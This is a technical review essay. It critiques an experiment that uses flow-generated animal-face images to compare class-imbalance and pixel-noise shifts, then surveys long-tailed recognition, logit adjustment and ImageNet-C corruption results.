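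Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used flows in this way earlier, in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. They gave each class its own normal distribution for z and used one flow for all classes. They proved that an invertible function does not change the Bayes error, so the error they computed for the normal distributions also applied to the flow's images. Their results also show how far a flow's distribution can be from the real one. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the flow's Bayes error was 2.46%, but the best networks of the time misclassified only 0.3% of the real photographs.

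A flow can generate plausible images and still classify them poorly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that training rewards a flow for describing the whole image, and the label is a tiny part of that description. Knowing which of three classes an image belongs to provides at most 1.1 nats of information, whereas the log-density of an image is typically in the thousands. A standard class-conditional flow classified only 56.8% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Bayes' rule still gives the correct class probabilities for images drawn from the flow itself, but a "true" probability of 99% for dog may be wrong for a real photograph.

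### The temperature of 500

The log-densities of an image under two classes can differ by hundreds of nats, and Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of practically 0 and 1. For AFHQ, Khorasani and colleagues smooth the probabilities with a temperature of 500. They do not explain how they apply it, but the usual method is to divide the log-densities by the temperature before using Bayes' rule. If an image's log-density is 2,000 nats higher for cat than for dog, the unsmoothed probability of dog is e^−2000. Dividing by 500 reduces the gap to 4 nats and raises the probability of dog to 1.8%.

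The smoothed values are no longer the true label probabilities of the flow's distribution, but if the classes have equal shares, the most likely class stays the same. Theisen and colleagues also vary a "temperature", but theirs changes the spread of z, which produces a new distribution with its own images and true label probabilities.

Two of the reported figures are inconsistent. Khorasani and colleagues give the average remaining uncertainty about the class as 0.012 nats, or 0.017 bits, and the information that an image carries about its class as 1.577 bits. These should add up to the uncertainty before seeing the image, which is at most 1.585 bits for three classes, but they add up to 1.594 bits. Perhaps the two figures come from different temperatures.

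The Bayes error is probably safer. If Khorasani and colleagues counted how often the most likely class was wrong, the temperature makes no difference. If they averaged the smoothed probabilities, smoothing can only have raised the figure. So for exact draws from the flow, 0.23% should be at worst an overestimate.

### Which images the density describes

The images may not be exact draws from the known distribution. Zhai and colleagues found that a flow produces better pictures if they add Gaussian noise to the training photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for AFHQ on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. The flow then learns the distribution of noisy photographs, so its raw output is noisy too. To clean it, they move each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the log-density. The cleaned images look better, but the flow's density no longer describes their distribution. A successor to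 TarFlow, described in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), still denoises each image after generating it.

Khorasani and colleagues also train with noise of 0.07, but do not say whether they clean the images they give to classifiers. They report that pixel-level texture varies only 56% to 69% as much as in real photographs, which suggests they do clean them. If so, their label probabilities and Bayes error are approximations for the images in the experiment. If not, the "clean" images already contain noise of 0.07 before anyone adds more.

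### Design and results

Each run begins with 5,000 generated images. Khorasani and colleagues draw the number of images per class at random according to the intended shares, then take that many from a fixed pool. In the noisy settings, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 and clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. They use four fifths of the altered images for training and one fifth for validation.

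The classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Khorasani and colleagues replace its last layer with one for three classes and train the network for 40 epochs (passes through the data). They run each of the ten settings three times with different random seeds and test every run on the same 2,000 unaltered images, with equal class shares.

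In the table, ± marks the standard deviation over the three runs. "Label KL" is the KL divergence between the class shares in training and equal shares.

| Class shares in training | Noise | Label KL (nats) | Test accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0.0001 | 97.67 ± 0.10 | 0 | 98.20 ± 0.26 |
| 40/35/25 | 0 | 0.018 | 97.58 ± 0.10 | −0.08 | 98.10 ± 0.44 |
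| 50/30/20 | 0 | 0.070 | 97.45 ± 0.13 | −0.22 | 98.40 ± 0.60 |
| 60/25/15 | 0 | 0.158 | 97.40 ± 0.09 | −0.27 | 98.70 ± 0.20 |
| 70/20/10 | 0 | 0.293 | 97.38 ± 0.20 | −0.28 | 98.80 ± 0.26 |
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 97.58 ± 0.12 | −0.08 | 98.13 ± 0.35 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 95.70 ± 0.87 | −1.97 | 98.00 ± 0.35 |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 76.92 ± 13.02 | −20.75 | 98.03 ± 0.42 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 97.03 ± 0.38 | −0.63 | 98.80 ± 0.44 |
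| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 0.293 | 95.65 ± 1.03 | −2.02 | 99.27 ± 0.58 |

Class imbalance alone never causes a drop of more than 0.3 points. Noise of 0.05 causes an even smaller drop, but the drop grows to 2 points at 0.10 and more than 20 at 0.15.

The two settings that combine imbalance and noise give no clear sign that either makes the other's effect worse. With shares of 50/30/20 and noise of 0.05, the loss is 0.63 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses, but the excess is smaller than the spread between runs. With shares of 70/20/10 and noise of 0.10, the loss is 2.02 points, slightly less than the sum. Khorasani and colleagues did not combine imbalance with noise of 0.15, where an interaction might have been easier to see.

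### The claim about equal divergence

Khorasani and colleagues conclude from these results that the type of shift matters far more than its size. They report that noise of 0.15 produces a KL divergence comparable to that of the class imbalances but reduces accuracy by about 20 points. They also fit a straight line to accuracy loss against KL divergence and obtain an R² of 0.042, so divergence accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the losses. *What Lies Beneath the Curve?* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues), a retitled version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, repeats the claim about divergence in its abstract.

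In the appendix to the original version, however, Khorasani and colleagues calculate the divergence from the class labels alone. This gives the KL(y) term of the chain rule but omits KL(x|y), the term that noise changes. All three settings with noise and balanced classes therefore have a divergence of about 0.0001 nats, the same as the baseline. They acknowledge that this measure is insensitive to noise, so they list the noise level next to it. The experiment has no measured divergence for the noise to compare with 0.293.

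The R² appears to have the same flaw. Repeating the fit for all 30 runs from the published means and standard deviations, using label KL, gives 0.042 again. By far the largest losses occur where label KL is almost zero, so the fitted line predicts smaller losses at larger divergences. The fit shows only that a measure of class imbalance cannot predict the damage from noise. For the average losses in the five settings without noise, R² is about 0.70, although those losses are tiny.

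The reported shift results do not depend on the flow's density. Computing the label KL requires only label counts, and adding noise requires only the images, so anyone could run the same experiment on the original AFHQ photographs.

### Why noisy images have no formula

The flow gives the density of any single image, but a noisy image could have come from many different originals. To find its density, one must multiply the density of every possible original by the probability density of the noise needed to get from one to the other, and add up the results:

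p_noisy(x′|y) = ∫ p(x|y) N(x′ − x; 0, σ²I) dx

The integral runs over all 196,608 pixel values and generally has no closed form when p(x|y) comes from a flow. *Density Deconvolution with Normalizing Flows* (2020) deals with the same integral when training a flow to learn the distribution of clean data from noisy measurements. It describes the likelihood as intractable and uses approximate inference.

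The flow gives only the density of unaltered images, so computing log p(x|y) for the noisy images gives only one of the two terms in the KL divergence.

Clipping also sets some pixel values to exactly −1 or 1. A flow gives zero probability to any exact value, so strictly speaking the divergence of the clipped images from the flow's distribution is infinite. Clipping the unaltered images too could make the divergence finite, but then the flow's formula would not describe either set of images.

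### A rough estimate of the missing divergence

Leaving clipping aside, we can at least put an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose the flow has learned its training distribution perfectly, so that its raw output consists of clean pictures plus independent pixel noise of 0.07. Adding noise of 0.05 raises the noise variance from 0.0049 to 0.0074. For a single normally distributed value, the KL divergence is

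½ (r − 1 − ln r)

where r is the ratio of the new variance to the old, here 1.51. This gives 0.049 nats per pixel value, or about 9,600 nats for a whole image. The true divergence is lower, because the variation between pictures hides some of the change in noise. But even 1% of the limit would be 96 nats, more than 300 times the 0.293 nats of the 70/20/10 imbalance.

If this estimate is anywhere near right, the shift with the much larger divergence did less damage. Noise of 0.05 caused a loss of 0.08 points, and the imbalance caused a loss of 0.28. Noise with the same divergence as the imbalance, 0.293 nats, would be fainter still. At the upper limit, its standard deviation would be about 0.0035, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. If the true divergence were only 1% of the limit, the matching standard deviation would be about 0.011. Neither level of noise is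 likely to do measurable harm, since even 0.05 hardly did.

A stronger imbalance could not match the KL divergence of the 0.15 noise either. Starting from three equal classes, label KL cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.1 nats, even if only one class remains. So KL divergence may well be a poor guide to damage, as Khorasani and colleagues conclude, but not because noise does more damage than imbalance at equal divergence.

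### Why the network fails on clean images

The noise was in the training images, and accuracy collapsed on clean test images. Khorasani and colleagues did not train a network on clean images and then test it on noisy ones, so their results do not show how much a failing camera would reduce an existing classifier's accuracy.

The validation accuracies contradict their explanation that the collapse occurs because noise destroys the features classifiers depend on. The validation images contain the same noise as the training images, and even at 0.15 the network classifies 98.03% of them correctly, compared with 98.20% in the setting without noise. The noisy images therefore still contain nearly all the information needed to tell cats, dogs and wild animals apart. Accuracy collapses because what the network learns from noisy images does not transfer to clean ones.

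There are at least two possible explanations. The network may learn to rely on patterns specific to noisy images, or its batch-normalisation layers may be the problem. These layers rescale internal signals using averages stored during training, which may not fit the different signals that clean images produce. Recomputing the averages on clean images, without changing anything else in the network, would show how much of the loss the stored averages cause.

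Validation accuracy can also mislead developers when the validation images come from the training distribution. A developer who holds back part of the noisy training data for validation would see about 98% whether the accuracy on clean images is 97.6% or 76.9%. As the class shares go from balanced to 70/20/10, validation accuracy rises from 98.20% to 98.80%, while test accuracy falls from 97.67% to 97.38%. We would expect this if the network recognises the common class best, because that class makes up 70% of the validation images but only a third of the test images.

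### Why class imbalance could do little harm here

The small effect of imbalance is partly due to the choice of task. For training shares of 70/20/10 and equal test shares, the condition number is 7, so the two-prior bound limits an ideal learner's error to 7 times the Bayes error, or about 1.6%. With 60/25/15 the limit is 0.9%, and with 40/35/25 it is under 0.4%. Even in the worst case, imbalance could have raised an ideal learner's error by only about 1.4 percentage points.

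The actual network is not ideal, since its baseline error of 2.33% is ten times the reported Bayes error and already above the 1.6% limit. But one step of the same argument applies to any classifier. Moving from 70/20/10 to equal shares can multiply its error by at most 3.33, because the rarest class's share grows by that factor. The network's validation error at 70/20/10 is 1.20%, so its test error at equal shares should be at most about 4.0%, apart from sampling error. The measured error is 2.62%.

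In the 70/20/10 setting, the rarest of the three classes still has about 400 of the 4,000 training images. Elsewhere in the paper, Khorasani and colleagues trained several networks on only 100 generated images in total, and these networks reached accuracies of 92% to 96%, so 400 images for one class is plenty. In a dataset with hundreds of classes, a similar imbalance could leave some classes with only a handful of examples.

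Shift could also do more damage on a harder task. Khorasani and colleagues report a Bayes error of 4.03% for 64 × 64 images from a flow trained on ImageNet. With a condition number of 7, the limit for these images would be about 28%, but they did not run the shift experiment on them.

### Three runs per setting

At noise of 0.15, the three runs averaged 76.92%, with a standard deviation of 13.02 points. If this is the sample standard deviation, the best run must have scored between 84% and 92%, and the worst between 62% and 69%. All three runs therefore lost more than 5 points, so the damage is real, but its typical size is much less certain because the standard error of the average is about 7.5 points.

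The effect of imbalance is uncertain because the measured loss is small. A loss of 0.28 points is about six images out of 2,000, and accuracy across the runs at 70/20/10 has a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Average accuracy falls at every step from balanced to 70/20/10, which suggests a small real effect, but with only three runs, the true effect could still be zero. The experiment also used only one network design and one fixed test set, and running more seeds would not show whether the result depends on either one.

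### A repeat that would settle the question

A better experiment would give both shifts the same known divergence. A flow makes this possible if the experimenter changes the distribution of z instead of adding noise to the pixels. Because f is invertible, the KL divergence between two distributions of z equals the divergence between the resulting image distributions. Moving the mean of a standard normal distribution by a distance d produces a divergence of d²/2 nats. To match the 0.293 nats of the 70/20/10 imbalance, the experimenter would move the mean of z by 0.77 in every class and keep the class shares equal.

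The damage would depend on the direction of the move. A typical z has a length of about 443, so a move of 0.77 in a random direction would probably change the images imperceptibly. The experiment should therefore include many random directions and some chosen to do as much damage as possible, such as those that make cats look more like dogs. If imbalance did less damage than nearly all of these moves, the claim would hold at equal divergence. If only the chosen directions did more damage than imbalance, the answer would depend on which input shifts people expect.

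Pixel noise would need a different source of images, such as a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions. Adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian mixture produces another Gaussian mixture, so without clipping, the densities of the original and noisy images both have formulas. Averaging the logarithm of their ratio over enough noisy images then gives the KL divergence to any desired accuracy. The images would be less realistic than TarFlow's, but networks could still learn to classify them.

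For either source, the experimenter should train networks on altered and unaltered data and test each network on both. This would separate the damage caused by training on shifted data from the damage caused by testing on it. Twenty runs per setting would reduce the standard error at noise of 0.15 from 7.5 points to about 3, if the spread stayed the same. The class imbalance should also be more severe. Training shares of 98/1/1 have a label KL of 0.99 nats, close to the maximum for three classes, and they raise the two-prior limit for the AFHQ images from 1.6% to about 23%.

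## Experiments that change only the class proportions

When Khorasani and colleagues made three classes of animal faces unequal in training, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. In other experiments, it has fallen by more than 30. Most of these experiments use an unbalanced training set and a balanced test set, which changes the class prior but also leaves the network with few examples of the rare classes. A smaller number use one trained classifier and change only the class proportions of the test data. This isolates label shift, which can also reduce accuracy by tens of points if the classifier's recall differs a lot between classes.

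### Unequal training sets, balanced test sets

In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) removed training images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to create two patterns of class imbalance. Under step imbalance, every class is either common or rare, and all the rare classes are the same size. Under linear imbalance, class sizes rise in equal steps, for example from 500 to 5,000 images in steps of 500. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, which is 10 in this example.

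The study found that imbalance harms networks, using the area under the ROC curve as its main measure rather than accuracy. This area is the chance that a network scores a random member of a class higher than a random non-member. With two classes, a prior correction moves every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so a fall in this measure reflects damage that the correction cannot repair.

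Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, report accuracy at a range of ratios. They made "long-tailed" versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, by making each class smaller than the one before by a fixed percentage. At a ratio of 100, the classes of CIFAR-10 have 5,000, 2,997, 1,796 and so on down to 50 training images. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-layer network trained from scratch on each version and tested on balanced data.

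| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10: images in rarest class | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: images in rarest class | CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 93.39 | 500 | 70.93 |
| 10 | 500 | 86.39 | 50 | 55.71 |
| 20 | 250 | 82.23 | 25 | 51.14 |
| 50 | 100 | 74.81 | 10 | 43.85 |
| 100 | 50 | 70.36 | 5 | 38.32 |
| 200 | 25 | 65.68 | 2 | 34.84 |

At a ratio of 100, the loss is 23 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 33 on CIFAR-100, with no change to the pixels.

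### Too few examples or the wrong prior?

A rare class has a low prior, which makes the network less likely to predict it, and few examples, which make it hard to learn. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the rarest class has five training images. A network would probably recognise that class poorly even if every other class had five images too. The training set also shrinks from 50,000 images to about 10,900.

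The total number of images seems to matter less than how many classes have few images. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) also tests step imbalance, in which half the classes are rare. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the step version has 25,250 training images, about twice as many as the long-tailed version, but its accuracy is 63.3%, compared with 70.4% for the long-tailed version. Five classes in the step version have only 50 images each, compared with one in the long-tailed version.

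One way to separate the two causes is to keep the same rare-class images and equalise the proportions. Undersampling discards images of common classes, and oversampling repeats images of rare ones. Buda and colleagues found that oversampling worked best in almost all of their settings. Since oversampling helped without adding new images, some of the harm must come from the proportions themselves. But it did not match the results from the original balanced data, so some must also come from the shortage of rare-class images.

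Oversampling doesn't always help, though. When Cao and colleagues drew rare classes more often throughout training, accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100 hardly changed (70.6%), and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 38.3% to 33.4%. When they trained on the natural proportions first and resampled only in the last phase, accuracy rose to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on CIFAR-100.

To find out why, they trained a linear classifier on balanced data, using the features each network had before that last phase. The features from plain training worked best. Repeating the same few images apparently teaches a network worse features, which can cancel the benefit of equal proportions. If resampling doesn't help, that is therefore only weak evidence that the prior was harmless.

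### Logit adjustment

A cleaner method leaves training alone and corrects the prior afterwards. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from a network's logits, the raw scores f_y(x) that it turns into probabilities. They predict the class y with the largest value of

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where π_y is the share of class y in the training data and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, this is the Bayes correction for a target with equal classes, written in logarithms. Other values of τ compensate for poorly calibrated scores.

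Suppose a network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100 gives a photograph a logit of 5.0 for "aeroplane", the most common class, and 2.0 for "truck", the rarest. If we ignore the other classes, the probability of "aeroplane" is about 95%. Aeroplanes make up 40.3% of the training images and trucks 0.403%, so −log π is 0.91 for aeroplanes and 5.51 for trucks. Adding these to the logits gives adjusted scores of 5.91 and 7.51, which changes the prediction to "truck", with a probability of about 83%.

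Menon and colleagues also applied the adjustment during training. They added τ log π_y to each logit in the loss function, then predicted from the unadjusted logits. The next table gives accuracy on balanced test data. ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed subset of ImageNet, and iNaturalist 2018 contains 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species, with a natural imbalance ratio of 500.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
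|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.84 | 38.36 | 46.89 | 61.34 |
| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 77.40 | 41.76 | 50.34 | 66.02 |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 80.92 | 42.10 | 50.44 | 66.20 |
| Adjusted during training, τ = 1 | 77.67 | 43.89 | 51.11 | 66.36 |

With τ = 1, correcting the trained network recovers between 3.4 and 4.7 points. We can estimate roughly how much of the damage was due to the prior by comparing this with the accuracy that Cui and colleagues measured on the full, balanced data. The correction recovers 3.4 of about 33 lost points on CIFAR-100, or a tenth, and 4.6 of about 21 on CIFAR-10, or a little over a fifth. The best τ raises the share on CIFAR-10 to two fifths, but this is optimistic because τ was free to fit the results.

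The prior can also account for all the lost accuracy, as in another experiment by Menon and colleagues. They drew 10,000 two-dimensional training points from two overlapping normal distributions centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 5% of the points in the first class, and fitted a straight boundary. The rare class had about 500 examples, which is plenty for fitting a straight line. If the variance is 1 in every direction, the best boundary for the training proportions has an average error of 18.1% over the two classes, compared with 7.9% for the best boundary for equal classes. Training with the adjusted loss came close to the best possible error.

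### What the correction can miss

In real networks, logit adjustment separates the effect of the prior from the effect of scarcity only approximately, because it can leave part of the prior's effect in place. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the adjustment works fully only if the network is calibrated. The class shares may also be the wrong estimate of the prior to use in the adjustment. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating the prior from the trained network's output probabilities, since these need not match the class counts.

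*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the assumption that p(x|y) is the same in training and testing. The training and test images of a rare class may come from the same population, but a few training images represent it poorly. The test images then lie far from one another and from what the network has learned, and adding a constant to the class's score cannot fix this.

Combining two corrections for class imbalance can also overcorrect. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a network trained with extra image augmentation on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100 scored 45.8% with resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%. Each method alone already adjusts the network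 for equal class proportions, so using both favours the rare classes.

Menon and colleagues explain that giving the rare classes more weight in the loss has no effect once a network fits every training example perfectly, because there is no loss left to reweight. Strong weights can also disrupt training. In experiments by Cao and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with step imbalance at a ratio of 100, a weighted loss cut accuracy from 38.6% to 21.3%.

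### Long-tailed benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) covers long-tailed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ImageNet-LT, iNaturalist 2018 and Places-LT, a collection of scenes. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) still applies logit adjustment after training, and lists published results for CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100. It groups the classes by how many training images they have:

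| Method | Many images | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.60 | 36.90 | 11.90 | 38.50 |
| Weight balancing | 72.60 | 51.86 | 32.63 | 53.35 |

Weight balancing, a specialised training method, gains 15 points. It improves even the common classes by 8 points, so it must do more than correct the prior. The result is still over 17 points below the 70.9% that Cui and colleagues reached with balanced data, though they used a different, 32-layer network.

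*Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that LiVT, a transformer that doesn't use a foundation model, reaches 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, with 73.6% on common classes and 41.0% on rare ones. On Places-LT, it reaches 40.8% overall, with 48.1% on common classes and 27.5% on rare ones.

Many recent methods instead start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. They often use CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. The model is then fine-tuned on the long-tailed training set, where the class proportions are still unequal, but it may already have been trained on many pictures of the rare classes. If scarcity of examples causes most of the damage, pretraining should help rare classes most.

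*SciLT* (2026) reports that pretraining gives large gains over training from scratch on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, especially on rare classes. On iNaturalist 2018, it improves overall accuracy only marginally and slightly lowers accuracy on common species. *SciLT* suggests that pretraining may help less when the target images and categories are far from those in the pretraining data, as they probably are when the task is to distinguish similar species.

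The newer methods differ by small amounts. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning* beats LIFT, the method from *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, by 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 at imbalance ratios of 100, 50 and 10. The improvement is almost as large under mild imbalance as under severe, so it probably has little to do with the class prior.

CLIP can also work as a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with written class names and needs no labelled examples of the task. Logit adjustment then has no class counts to use, although the model may still be biased towards some names. The approach of *Prior2Posterior* could in principle estimate the missing prior from the model's average predictions. However, if the images come from an unlabelled target population, a high average for "dog" could mean either that the model is biased towards that class or that the population contains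 many dogs.

### New proportions for a trained classifier

To simulate label shift at test time, an experimenter can draw examples from an ordinary test set in new proportions. Each class keeps its own pool of images, so p(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe three recipes:

- **Tweak-one shift** gives one class a share ρ and divides the rest evenly among the others. With ten classes, ρ = 0.1 means no shift, ρ = 0 removes the class and ρ = 1 leaves nothing else.
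- **Knock-out shift** removes a fraction δ of one class. Lipton and colleagues remove it from the training and validation data, so the class is more common in the test data than the network expects.
- **Dirichlet shift** draws all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how unequal they are. With ten classes, each share averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for α = 10, 9 for α = 1 and 21 for α = 0.1.

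Averaging over many shifts can make label shift look harmless under these recipes. If each class's share is raised in turn, or if the shares come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, every class has the same share on average. Accuracy is the average of the class recalls weighted by these shares, so a fixed classifier has the same mean accuracy as on balanced data, apart from sampling error, however large the shifts are. The damage appears only in how much accuracy varies between individual test sets.

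Such an experiment can still show how much a correction improves accuracy. Lipton and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated the new class proportions from unlabelled test data, then retrained with each class weighted by the estimated ratio of its new proportion to its old one, which improved accuracy. They warn that correcting when no shift has occurred might damage a classifier, and suggest correcting only after a test has detected a shift.

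### Losses calculated from recall

If we know a classifier's recall on each class, we can calculate its error under any label shift without a new experiment. Cao and colleagues trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones after removing 90% of the negative reviews from the training set. It misclassified 2.9% of positive reviews and 70.8% of negative ones. If the test data had the training proportions of ten to one, the overall error would be 9.0%. With equal classes it is 36.8%, and with only negative reviews it would be 70.8%. Moving from the training proportions to equal classes therefore raises the error by 28 points, even though the reviews within each class stay the same.

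This network was far from the ideal learner of the two-prior bound, which would already have had the lowest possible error at the proportions it was trained on. Cao and colleagues reduced the error with equal classes to 17.8% by using a loss function that requires a wider margin for rare classes and by giving those classes more weight late in training. At the original ten to one, the network trained this way would have an error of 7.3%, also lower than the earlier 9.0%.

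The plain CIFAR-100 network in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* shows a similar pattern. By the usual definition, "many" classes have over 100 training images each and "few" classes have under 20, so the two groups contain about 81% and 3% of the training images. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, accuracy would be about 59%, assuming all classes within a group have the same recall. Accuracy is 38.5% when the test classes are equally common, and it would be 11.9% if only the "few" classes appeared.

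### How much a correction recovers

The long-tailed results of Menon and colleagues also measure recovery under a test-time shift, because the same network is trained on data with unequal class proportions and tested on balanced data. The gain of 3 to 5 points is similar to the 3.5 points in the experiment by Saerens and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, however, the gain of 3.4 points recovers only about a sixth of the roughly 20 points lost to the shift.

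A correction can raise accuracy more when the target proportions are also unequal. Logit adjustment extends to this case by adding the logarithm of each class's target share. Cao and colleagues used a related method that sets the training margins according to the known target shares. They trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, then shuffled which classes were common in the test set. On two such test sets, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.6% and from 71.6% to 87.1%.

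The training method alone adds about 7 points on balanced test data, so perhaps 9 of the 16 points come from knowing the target shares. Knowing the shares helps when they are unequal, because a classifier that knows which class makes up 40% of the test data can use that knowledge in every doubtful case.

In practice, the new class proportions are often unknown, and errors in estimating them reduce the gain. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, the best results among earlier methods came from Alexandari and colleagues, who combined calibration with the maximum-likelihood estimate of Saerens and colleagues. In *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, Wen, Betken and Hang (2023) found that accuracy improves as the number of unlabelled target examples grows, then levels off. Their method outperformed other corrections most on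 data with many classes.

### When prior change hurts

Label KL, which measures how unequal the training classes are, predicts the damage poorly even when only the class proportions change. The next table compares three experiments with similar label KL.

| Training data | Label KL (nats) | Images in rarest class | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated animal faces, 70/20/10 | 0.29 | about 400 | 0.3 |
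| CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | 0.23 | 500 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ratio 10 | 0.20 | 50 | 15.2 |

The comparison isn't controlled. The CIFAR networks were trained from scratch, and their training sets shrank by about 60% when the classes were made unbalanced, while Khorasani and colleagues used a pretrained network and kept the total at 5,000 images. These differences, along with how little the animal classes overlap, help explain why Khorasani and colleagues' result does not generalise.

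When classes overlap, as the two bell curves do, the prior itself affects the error. Menon and colleagues had plenty of examples in their two-dimensional experiment, but many points could have come from either class, and using the wrong prior more than doubled the error.

On long-tailed CIFAR, the scarcity of images in the rare classes matters more than the prior, and correcting the prior recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. Scarcity also explains why the same imbalance ratio can do different amounts of damage. A ratio of 10 between the largest and smallest classes leaves 500 training images in the rarest class of CIFAR-10 but only 50 in the rarest class of CIFAR-100, where accuracy falls by about twice as many points.

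Having many classes seems to hurt accuracy mainly because it makes overlap and scarcity more likely. Cui and colleagues also tested CIFAR-20, which has the same photographs as CIFAR-100 but groups them into 20 broader classes. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 lowers accuracy by 16 points with 10 classes, 18 with 20 and 17 with 100, so the number of classes makes little difference over this range. A large loss can also occur with few classes, since the film-review network lost 28 points with only two.

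## Experiments that corrupt only the inputs

The opposite experiment keeps each class's share of the data fixed and changes how the images look. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly, but only about 39% of the damaged ones. Many current models lose much less accuracy, partly because their training data already contain blurred and noisy pictures.

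### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels)
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
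- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) lists 50,000 images for each version. Every photograph appears in all 75 with its original label, so p(y) never changes.

This makes ImageNet-C a clean test of class-conditional shift, because any fall in accuracy must come from a fall in recall. The shift occurs at test time, whereas in the flow experiment by Khorasani and colleagues it occurs in training.

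To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Under brightness changes, for example, AlexNet's error averages 56.5%, and ResNet-50's CE is 57%, so its own error is about 32%.

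A network can achieve a low mCE by being more accurate on everything. To compare how much accuracy each network loses, the relative mCE subtracts its clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. In 2019, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Converted back to error rates, the published scores show that AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's rose from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 was more accurate on both, but it lost 37 points and AlexNet lost 35. Some larger networks lost less, such as ResNeXt-101, which had a relative mCE of 80.1%.

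The average also hides large differences between corruptions. Brightness changes cost ResNet-50 about 8 points and impulse noise about 52.

### Scores of recent models

*DINOv3* (2025) compared large image networks by training a simple classifier on the features of each. The DINOv3 network, which learns from images without labels, classified 88.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, slightly fewer than PEcore (89.3%) and SigLIP 2 (89.1%). But it did best on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, with 19.6 against 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Robustness to corruption no longer follows clean accuracy as closely as it did in 2019.

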